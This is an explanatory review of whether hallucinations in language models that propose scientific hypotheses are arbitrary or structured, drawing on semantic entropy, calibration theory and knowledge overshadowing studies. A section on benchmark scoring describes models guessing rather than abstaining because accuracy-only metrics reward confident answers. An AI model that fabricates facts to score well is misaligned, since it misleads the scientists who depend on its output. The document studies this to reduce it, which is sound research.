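# Hallucination in language models that propose scientific hypotheses: structured patterns or random error?

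## What counts as a hallucination in a hypothesis, and what "random" would mean

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Scientists now use them to propose research ideas, such as two drugs worth testing together or a link between fields that rarely cite each other. These proposals often contain errors, such as a citation to a paper that does not exist or a protein function that nobody has reported, written as fluently as the parts that are true. Such errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning model output presented as fact that is false or has no support in the available evidence.

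Whether such errors are arbitrary matters in practice. If they are, a scientist can only check everything, or rerun the request and see what changes. If they follow patterns in the request, the training data or the model, some of them are predictable, and a pattern might even help a scientist find a good idea. But people use both "hallucination" and "random" in several senses, and answering the question requires choosing one sense for each.

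### How a language model produces text

A model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in that vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, set out what follows. A formula turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

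$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less probable next token. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes $T = 1$ as leaving the learned probabilities unchanged. Lower values concentrate probability on the top-scoring token, and higher values spread it out. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of four tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column below, which is not in their table, gives the chance that two independent draws pick the same token, calculated as the sum of the squared probabilities.

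| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Two draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 76% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 47% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 32% |

The software then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose slice of that interval contains it. It appends the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. An early draw therefore affects everything after it. For example, once a sentence names the wrong gene, the model scores every later token based on text that includes that error.

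No step in a language model's token-by-token generation checks whether the text is true. Training raised the scores of tokens that tend to follow a given context, so a false continuation can score highly if it fits the context well.

Hydari and Iqbal point out that even the random draw of tokens is repeatable if the model, text, settings and random number generator's starting seed stay the same. At temperature zero, most software picks the most probable token. Outputs from commercial services can still vary a little, because the way a provider batches requests and rounds numbers may change the probabilities before sampling.

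### Four outputs that share one name

The clearest case of hallucination is a false statement about known facts, which a reader can quickly check in a reference work. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D.

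An invented source is also checkable, at least in principle. *CiteAudit* (2026) defines it as a plausible-looking reference for which no authoritative record matches all the essential details, such as title, authors and venue. Such references are harder to count than to define. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and classed 66% as total fabrications. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited references generated by several models and classed only 6.0% of the unverified ones as outright fabrications, meaning that they resembled no indexed publication.

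These figures are not in direct conflict. One sample holds references that had already got past authors and reviewers, the other holds references from the models themselves, and the two sorting methods differ. The audit also has an awkward feature: 58.3% of its "hallucinated" citations fell in a class it labels probable real, meaning likely real papers that narrowly missed the matching threshold. More than half of that count may not be hallucination at all. (Both works concern citations in general rather than citations attached to hypotheses.)

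Another kind of hallucination is an invented mechanism or result offered as support for something else. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, a model from 2023, what the protein STARD10 does. The reference answer is that it transfers lipids. The model's answers included suppressing a growth-signalling pathway, organising the cell's skeleton and regulating genetic recombination. This was a factual question, not a request for ideas, but research proposals use claims of this kind as their rationale. Invented mechanisms, results and sources are all fabrications, meaning hallucinations that name something that does not exist.

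A prompt can also introduce the fabrication. In *Valuable Hallucinations*, Chen and Wang (2025) describe a model that was asked about the use of "CCCC formulas" in chemistry. No such formulas exist, but the model expanded the letters into concentration, composition, cross-interaction and curvature, and explained how the formulas work. Chen and Wang count this answer as valuable because it might inspire research. It might, but it is still a fabrication because it presents nonexistent formulas as existing chemistry.

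The remaining kind of output is a new, untested claim. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for pairs of inexpensive drugs that might work together against a line of breast cancer cells, and found none of the pairs in the cancer literature. Each pair is an unsupported hypothesis, a claim that existing evidence neither confirms nor refutes.

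Real outputs mix these kinds within a sentence. For the pair cimetidine and disulfiram, GPT-4 suggested that cimetidine's reduction of gastric acid may enhance the damage that disulfiram does to the cells. Cimetidine does reduce gastric acid, and whether the two drugs reinforce each other was an open question, but the proposed connection makes little sense because cells in a dish aren't exposed to gastric acid. For furosemide and mebendazole, the model appealed to furosemide's effect on sodium reabsorption, which happens in the kidney. In the laboratory, the cimetidine pair scored −3.06 for synergy and the furosemide pair +0.72, where a positive score means that the pair did more than the stronger drug alone. The second score is too small to support much of a conclusion. Still, a poor rationale is different from a failed prediction, and labeling a whole proposal "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated"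 would hide that difference.

Some evaluations distinguish between kinds of failure. The instructions behind *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for errors in machine-written peer reviews, list fabrication and unsupported extension as separate categories. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, researchers had a model propose hypotheses from synthetic patient letters and graded its justifications separately from biological plausibility and novelty. With 80 letters, every justification was correct. With 160, most were only partly correct or wrong, but plausibility generally stayed moderate to high, so plausibility ratings alone would not have revealed the decline.

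### Unsupported is not the same as false

A hypothesis has to go beyond the evidence. Alkan, Sourav and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery*, describe it as a tentative explanation or prediction, put in a form that tests could refute, and they note that the ground truth is often incomplete or missing. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) gives the logical version. Starting from observations $o_1, \dots, o_n$, one looks for an $h$ such that

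$$h \models (o_1 \land o_2 \land \dots \land o_n)$$

so that if $h$ holds, the observations follow. Philosophers call this abduction. The entailment runs in one direction only: many different hypotheses can entail the same observations, and the observations do not say which of them is true.

This causes trouble for definitions of hallucination that come from question answering. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes $F(q)$ for the set of accepted responses to a query $q$ and counts any response outside that set as a hallucination. This definition works well for a question like "What is the target of sotorasib?" but badly for a request like "propose a new treatment". If $F(q)$ contains only established answers, every new idea is a hallucination, and if it contains every reasonable proposal, no untested idea is.

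The stricter reading can count a valuable new hypothesis as a hallucination. In 1986 Don Swanson connected two separate bodies of literature and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers and toes. Alkan and colleagues call this a landmark of literature-based discovery. If a language model had proposed the same idea a year earlier, the idea would not have been on any list of established answers.

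Li and colleagues extend the term to what they call procedural hallucination, in which every statement is true but nothing in the training data supports it. By that definition, a hypothesis that experiments later confirm could count as a hallucination. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024), which presents a system for rediscovering chemistry hypotheses, states that "all novel hypotheses come from the class of hallucination". This usage is coherent, but "hallucination" then no longer means error, and a hallucination rate computed this way measures novelty as much as unreliability.

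In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, the philosopher Rathkopf (2026) measures an output against the phenomenon it describes, which is better than measuring it against the training data. He defines a hallucination as an unintentional misrepresentation of its target that results from the model's own generative activity. This last condition excludes errors copied from the training data, which the broader definition used here includes. He observes that an output that falls between known patterns in the data may be a mistake or a discovery. Nobody yet knows whether an untested hypothesis misrepresents anything, so a grader can check its references and stated facts immediately but must leave the central claim unscored until there is evidence.

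Whether a claim is a hallucination also depends on how the model presents it. One hypothesis from the oncology study reads that, in certain lung cancer patients, a second mutation "is associated with a significantly increased risk" of severe colitis. The researchers had asked for hypotheses, so the sentence is a proposal. In a literature review without that context, the same sentence would report a finding, and it would be a hallucination because it isn't based on data from real patients.

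### What would count as structure

A language model samples its words from a learned distribution, so all its statements, true or false, are random in a trivial sense. But that distribution is uneven. In the toy table, two draws at $T = 1$ agree 47% of the time, against 25% if all four tokens were equally likely. Whether an error is random or structured therefore depends on what it is compared with. An error is structured if the input, repeated runs or other models predict its rate or content better than a stated chance baseline does. Four tests apply this definition.

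1. The input predicts the error. The baseline is a guess that every prompt has the same hallucination rate.
2. The error recurs when someone reruns the same prompt. The baseline is the rate at which two answers would match by chance, and the temperature needs stating, since the table shows agreement falling from 76% to 32% with no change in the scores.
3. Other models make the same error. The baseline is the overlap expected if the models erred independently.
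4. The pattern bears on whether the idea is true. The baseline is how often comparable ideas, chosen without the model, turn out to be right.

An error can pass the first three tests but fail the fourth. For example, a model that attaches the same nonexistent gene function to every proposal is highly predictable but of no use to a biologist. A high plausibility rating doesn't pass the fourth test either, because it reflects a rater's judgement that the idea is coherent and fits known science.

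### A worked example

For the test on inputs, suppose we run each of ten prompts many times and mark every output 1 if it contains a hallucination and 0 if it does not. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with rate $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so if half of all outputs get a 1, the total variance is 0.25.

Suppose that five of ten prompts yield a hallucination 90% of the time and the other five 10% of the time. The average rate is 50%, and each prompt's rate differs from it by 0.4, so the variance between prompts is 0.4², or 0.16. The variance between reruns of the same prompt is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The total variance is therefore 0.25, and the prompt accounts for 0.16/0.25, or 64%, of it. If all ten prompts instead have a rate of 50%, the variance between prompts is zero, the variance between reruns is 0.25, and the prompt accounts for none of the total. The average rate is 50% in both cases, so it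 is not enough to tell them apart.

If ten identical prompts each have a 50% chance of producing a hallucination and each is run five times, their observed rates will vary by chance, with a variance of about 0.25/5 = 0.05. A naive calculation will then attribute 20% of the total variance to the prompts. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, subtract this chance variance from the variance between items, and note that a single run per item cannot separate the two. Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem, because the variance between reruns vanishes and all the remaining variance is attributed to the prompts by construction, as the variance analysis in *Brittlebench* (2026) shows.

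No measurement mentioned so far applies this split to hypotheses, but figures exist for related tasks. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per prompt, at a temperature of 0.3. Among the 14 models with consistent settings, the problem accounted for between 59% and 95% of the variance in passing or failing, with a median of 74%. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the prompt explained 36.43% of the variance in originality. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained only 4.22% of the variance and reruns explained 33.70%. The prompt's share evidently depends heavily on what is measured, so neither study's figures can be used to predict its share for fabricated mechanisms.

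The split also measures only how often errors occur. If ten prompts had the same 50% rate, the model could invent the same paper every time it hallucinated, and the calculation would still return zero. If a second model had the same rates as the first on the same prompts, 90% on five and 10% on five, both would hallucinate together in 41% of paired runs, well above the 25% expected if their errors were unrelated across prompts. Their false statements might still have nothing in common, so matching content is much stronger evidence of a shared source than matching failure.

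### Three views

Farquhar and colleagues argue that many fabrications are confabulations, arbitrary wrong answers that change when the model is asked the same question again. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across reruns, can flag them. A second view is that fabrications follow learned associations, so that a model recombines pieces of real material into something similar but wrong. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* supports this view for citations. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues take a third view, that invented facts and references have no place in science but some hallucinations are usable hypotheses that a laboratory can test.

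## The case that fabrications are arbitrary

A model that lacks a fact may make up a different answer each time it is asked. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Nothing in the question favours one of these dates over the others, so we can probably learn little from which ones the model produced.

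According to the view that fabrications are arbitrary, many invented mechanisms and references are like these dates. The evidence comes from work on question answering rather than hypothesis generation. It consists of a method for measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning and a theory of why models give baseless answers.

### Measuring variation in meaning

Farquhar and colleagues look for confabulations by running the same prompt many times, changing only the random seed. Comparing the answers word by word would overstate the variation, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but not in meaning. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by measuring how much the answers vary in meaning.

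1. The model answers the same question ten times at temperature 1.
2. A language model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) judges which answers entail each other, given the question. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other.
3. A formula turns the sizes of the groups into one number:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$. One version of the method calculates $p_c$ from the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. A simpler version uses the share of the ten answers that fall in the group, and it performed about as well.

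If the ten answers split into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three terms are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, and $H$ is about 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If all ten answers mean the same thing, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because $\ln 1 = 0$. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum, $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. The formula doesn't account for whether answers are true, so ten identical wrong answers also score 0.

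Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of 400 test questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and school mathematics. They scored it and three other methods by the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer is true, 0.691 for entropy over exact wording, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

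The grouping step can fail. When asked for the launch date of a television service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". These answers are compatible, but the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

Longer texts need an extra step because two versions of a biography may differ without either being wrong, for example when one describes the person's family and the other their job. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-documented people into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. A model wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered every question three more times. The entropy of those answers again detected false claims better than the comparison methods did.

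The same problem is worse when a model is asked for research ideas. Ten runs may yield ten different proposals without a single error, so high entropy across proposals is not evidence that they are wrong. The biography procedure could in principle still test the factual claims in a proposal's rationale, such as what a protein does.

### How many wrong answers are arbitrary?

Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations are a principal category of error because semantic entropy beat the trained classifier, even though the classifier can also catch other kinds of error. This is weak evidence, since the classifier was a simple logistic regression and beating it is little indication of what share of the errors were arbitrary. The researchers also withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study. Withholding them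 favours errors that come from missing knowledge.

A later experiment gives a more direct estimate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed successor to their 2025 paper. They added a consistency check in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The paper reports accuracy and a net score (correct answers minus wrong ones), so subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

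| Model | Wrong without check | Wrong with check | Correct without check | Correct with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

For three of the models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers, which suggests that those answers changed when the model ran again. For Claude Opus 4.5, it removed about one third. Even without the check, Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the questions, while the other models declined 1% to 7%, so it may have already withheld many of the guesses that would have varied. The experiment was not a controlled comparison between models. The check also removed some correct answers, so inconsistency suggests an error but doesn't prove one.

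Of the results described here, these numbers best support the view because they are direct counts of errors by fairly recent models. But two answers are a small sample, the model graded its own consistency, and the questions were about isolated facts.

### Facts with no pattern to learn

Kalai and colleagues trace fabricated dates to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large body of examples. Spelling follows rules, so a model can learn it by seeing enough correctly spelled words, but it cannot use other people's birthdays to work out the birthday of someone the data never mentions.

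To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and colleagues compare generating a statement with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Let $V$ be the set of valid responses and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Take a mixture that is half valid responses, drawn from the training distribution, and half errors, drawn evenly from $E$. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this mixture: label a response valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and an error otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the mixture that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

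$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives them. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because whenever it isn't zero, rescaling the model's probabilities for those responses would improve its predictions.

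To apply the bound to the birthday case, suppose every answer in the training text is a date, and a model with no information spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies the whole valid half of the mixture, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. There are two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), and $\delta$ is zero because no response exceeds the threshold. The bound is $1 - 2/364$, or about 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

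To estimate how often a model faces a fact it has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once estimates the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. That 20% is a proxy for the facts the model has not seen at all, and the errors need not fall on the facts it saw once, since it may have memorised them.

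With $N$ training examples and a singly-seen share of $sr$, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99% and reads

$$\text{err} \geq sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $E_c$ is the set of possible errors for question $c$. For birthdays with $sr = 0.2$ and a billion examples, the two middle terms together come to about 0.01, which leaves a minimum error rate of 19% if the model is calibrated. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.9 and the bound is empty.

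The theory explains why models seldom err on national capitals, which appear often in training data, but often err on dates that appear in only one obituary. It explains invented references less well. Kalai and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that publications tend to appear in many places, such as journal pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so few of them should appear only once in training data. Yet references are a prominent source of hallucinations. They suggest that the cause may be that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, missing facts do not explain invented references, one of the most familiar kinds of fabrication in research proposals.

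### Arbitrary content at a predictable rate

If these theorems are right, such errors are structured in their rate, by the definition used here, even if their content is arbitrary. Someone who knows how often a type of fact occurs in the training data can predict that a model will do worse on obscure birthdays than on capitals, but not which wrong dates it will output. The same may hold for hypotheses. A model might be more likely to invent a function for an obscure protein than for a well-studied one, while the function it invents changes from run to run. Neither the theory nor the experiments so far have tested this.

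In Kalai and colleagues' theory, "arbitrary" describes a fact that nothing else in the data implies, whereas in Farquhar and colleagues' definition it describes an answer that changes between runs. If a model is calibrated, the first kind of arbitrariness leads to the second. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday has to spread its probability over many dates, so its answers will vary. A model that always answered "1 January" would have no more information, but its semantic entropy would be zero.

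The chat models that scientists use are trained further after pretraining, which can damage their calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A model can therefore come to repeat a baseless guess consistently. A consistent answer does not by itself show that the model has the relevant knowledge, and a recurring fabrication need not have an informative cause.

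### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A model that lacks a fact could output "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that common scoring rules discourage this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, and abstaining has an expected score of 0. Under this rule, guessing scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the other gave only partial credit.

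Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, answering with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, for example, an error costs 3 points, and answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%.

The consistency check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but it also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who ranks systems by accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. If the rule counted only correct answers, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. These results are good evidence that accuracy rankings penalize caution, but weaker evidence that such rankings cause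 models to guess, because the experiment did not involve training models under different scoring rules.

The tendency to guess varies widely between models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on the names of 200 invented microbial species and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA" for an unknown species. The models classified the nonexistent species in 33.6% of all responses. The rate ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct, a much smaller and older model. No model could have known anything about these species, so missing knowledge alone can't explain the difference. A researcher who knows which model produced an answer can therefore predict a good deal about the risk of fabrication.

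### Inevitable does not mean random

Other theorems show that hallucination is inevitable, which may seem to support the view that it is random. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) summarises the best-known proofs, by Xu and colleagues, which represent the truth as a computable function $f$ that assigns exactly one correct output to every input. A model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if, however many training examples it has seen, it gives the wrong output for at least one input.

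The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from the theory of computation. It starts with a list of the model's successive states during training and a list of all possible inputs. It then constructs $f$ so that its value on the $i$th input differs from the outputs of all of the first $i$ states. The third state, for instance, is wrong on the third input and on every later one. Every state is therefore wrong on infinitely many inputs. The same construction works for any collection of models that a computer program could list.

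Every computable model therefore gets some possible truth wrong. The proof constructs that truth specifically for the model, so it doesn't measure how often models err on questions people actually ask. The proof also applies to deterministic models, and anyone who knew such a model and the construction could calculate exactly where the model's errors fall.

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable for all language models. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' mathematics. Their function $f$ allows only one correct output per input, so "I don't know" counts as an error whenever $f$ gives something else, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as valid.

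Abstaining is less useful for a system meant to propose new ideas. Theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), which Kalai and colleagues cite, is more relevant to such systems. It shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or suffer mode collapse, meaning that it repeats a few answers although many valid ones exist. For these classes, variety therefore comes with some invalid outputs, but the work does not establish whether those outputs follow a pattern.

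All these theorems also assume that every output can be classified as valid or invalid in advance, but nobody can do this for an untested hypothesis. In Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, which *Innovation* (2026) builds on, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement were true.

### What semantic entropy leaves out

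Farquhar and colleagues restrict their claim to arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. They exclude cases in which a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception, gives false answers because training rewarded them, or makes systematic reasoning errors. They regard these errors as having different mechanisms but similar symptoms, and state that their method does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "confabulation" in the same narrow sense.

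The success of semantic entropy shows that many errors are arbitrary, but it can't show that fabrications in general are. An error that repeats at every run would always pass the consistency check. In the experiment with that check, wrong answers that passed still made up between 9% and 20% of all responses.

Even answers that vary may have something in common. Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting (a way of combining weak predictors) and online algorithms, DeepSeek one about algebraic methods for interactive learning, and Llama one about algorithms that learn and play games. If one model had produced all three, semantic entropy would have put them in three separate groups, just as it would titles about medieval law, marine biology and bridge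 design. But all three invented titles belong to roughly the right field, which random gap-filling does not explain.

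## The case that fabrications follow learned associations

Learned associations would explain why the three invented dissertation titles were all in roughly the right field. If a model has no record of a title, it produces one from words that usually appear with computer science dissertations.

The same can happen when the model has the right fact but a stronger association outweighs it. Either way, someone who knew the associations could predict something about what the model fabricates, as well as how often. The experiments that test this idea used factual questions, artificial sentences and short text completions, and none asked a model for a hypothesis.

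### When a common fact displaces a rare one

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) study pairs of true facts that share most of their wording. If one fact is much more common in the training data, the model may give the more common fact's answer to a question about the other. They call this knowledge overshadowing.

In an example with invented genes, diseases and numbers, a model's training data contains 100 sentences linking the gene VELT1 to Orlen ataxia and 4 linking VELT2 to Dunmore anaemia. A user asks, "Which disease do mutations in VELT2 cause?" Apart from the gene's name, the question fits both facts equally well, and the model gives the more common answer, "Orlen ataxia". It has combined parts of two true statements into a false one, although it never saw a false sentence in training.

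Zhang and colleagues relate the strength of this effect to three variables:

- Relative popularity, $P$, is the number of training statements of the common fact divided by the number for the rare one. Here it is 100/4, or 25.
- Relative length, $L$, is the length of the shared and distinguishing wording together, divided by the length of the distinguishing wording alone. If each word is one token, the question has six shared tokens and one distinguishing token, so $L$ is 7.
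- Model size, $S$, is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.

The outcome is a relative hallucination rate, $R$. It is the probability that the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by the probability that it gives the common answer to the common question. If the model answers "Orlen ataxia" to 90% of questions about VELT1 and 36% of questions about VELT2, $R$ is 0.36/0.90, or 0.4. Zhang and colleagues found that

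$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \quad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \quad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

where the Greek letters set the slopes and $P_c$, $L_c$ and $S_c$ are the points at which each line crosses zero. Because of the logarithm, multiplying $P$ by a given factor always adds the same amount to $R$. If $R$ were 0.2 at $P = 5$ and 0.4 at $P = 25$, it would be 0.6 at $P = 125$. The line must flatten at some point, since no probability can exceed 1, and the experiments only covered ratios up to 100 to 1. Zhang and colleagues also varied one quantity at a time, so the three formulas don't combine into a single one.

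To obtain these lines, Zhang and colleagues trained models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on sentences made of randomly chosen tokens. This let them control exactly how often each "fact" appeared and ensured that the data contained no falsehoods. Larger models showed more overshadowing, which the researchers attribute to stronger compression of the training data. The experiment measured only competition between paired facts, so it doesn't show that larger models make more errors overall.

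They then used the lines to predict error rates in models fine-tuned (trained further) on artificial facts about times, places and other subjects, written in ordinary English. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, which would be 4 percentage points for a true rate of 50%.

This is strong evidence for the law under controlled conditions, because the researchers fixed the lines before they saw the new results. However, they built the imbalance into the new data. In one set of training examples, five events had the answer "Dubai" and one had "Istanbul", and models tended to output the more common location whatever the event. A model that had learned only which answer was most common would do the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the popularity of facts precisely in large, natural datasets, so nobody can yet calculate $P$ for a typical question about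 a protein.

Their evidence from natural text is more anecdotal. They asked OLMo-7B, a model with a public training corpus, for outstanding female AI scientists, and its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, and it named Kaplan, who co-wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. The second error resembles a fabricated citation in a research proposal because it attaches a familiar name to the wrong work.

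#### Recovering the rare fact

If a common fact is outweighing a rare one, weakening the common association should bring the rare one back. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the model's probabilities for the full prompt, $X$, with its probabilities for a version, $X'$, in which they had masked the distinguishing words. They then scored each candidate token $y$ by

$$\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

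In the invented example, suppose the model gives Orlen ataxia a probability of 0.5 and Dunmore anaemia 0.3 when it sees the full question, and 0.6 and 0.1 when the gene's name is removed. The model would normally pick Orlen ataxia. The adjusted method subtracts the natural logarithm of the second probability from that of the first, which gives −0.18 for Orlen ataxia and 1.10 for Dunmore anaemia, so it picks Dunmore anaemia, the correct disease.

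This adjustment raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, from 41.4% to 65.0% on questions about the times of events and from 20.8% to 46.8% on synthetic sentences. In the cases it corrected, the model evidently already contained the rare fact. These errors therefore have a different cause from the invented birthdays, where the model had no fact to recover.

Generating several answers and choosing the most consistent one slightly lowered accuracy on the same two tasks, to 40.2% and 16.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this method may reinforce the bias towards popular knowledge. Overshadowing may therefore cause some of the repeated errors that consistency checks miss.

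Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), who introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, also used the idea to flag hallucinations before the model produced them. Their best F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of warnings that were right, was 82%.

### Tracing an error to words in the prompt

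Overshadowing concerns pairs of competing facts. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a more general account based on subsequences, which are sets of tokens that appear in a given order but not necessarily next to each other. They measure the association between a subsequence $s$ in the prompt and a piece of output $o$ as

$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \mid s)}{P(o)}$$

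If a model names a particular paper in 1% of all its outputs but in 20% of its outputs to prompts that contain certain words, $\Psi$ is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. A value of zero means the words don't change how often the model names the paper.

If subsequences act independently, the log-probability of an output is its baseline plus the sum of $\Psi$ over all the subsequences in the prompt. This can only be approximately true, because overlapping subsequences share words. Under this approximation, if a hallucination and the true continuation have similar baselines, the hallucination is more probable when its associations have the larger sum.

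One of their examples describes a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits this description, but OLMo-7B may continue with "Elton John", who was born in England. Elton John wrote songs for the Lion King, and this association makes his name more likely when the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" is added, even though the sentence gives no reason to think he is the singer.

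This account also allows for arbitrary errors. If the associations with the false continuation are much stronger than those with the true one, the model will be confidently wrong. If they are about equal, or all close to zero, the output depends on the random draw of tokens. Sun and colleagues place rare facts in this second group. A single model could therefore produce consistent fabrications about one protein and scattered ones about another.

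#### Testing the suspected cause

To find out which words trigger a given hallucination, Sun and colleagues use a search followed by a separate test.

1. They create 512 variants of the original prompt, replacing random tokens with tokens whose embeddings are similar. "Born", for instance, might become "died" or "founded".
2. They measure how strongly each token in the original prompt predicts the hallucination across these variants.
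3. They keep the 20 best candidates, extend each by one token, and repeat until they have a subsequence of the desired length.
4. They insert that subsequence into new prompts, filling the gaps with random tokens or with text from other language models, and count how often the same hallucination returns.

The last step matters because it tests the trigger outside the context in which the search found it. Sun and colleagues compared their method with standard ways of scoring each token's importance, letting each method keep half of the original prompt. Averaged over seven tasks, the hallucination returned 46.5% of the time with their method on Llama-70B, compared with 19.8% for the best other method. On OLMo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

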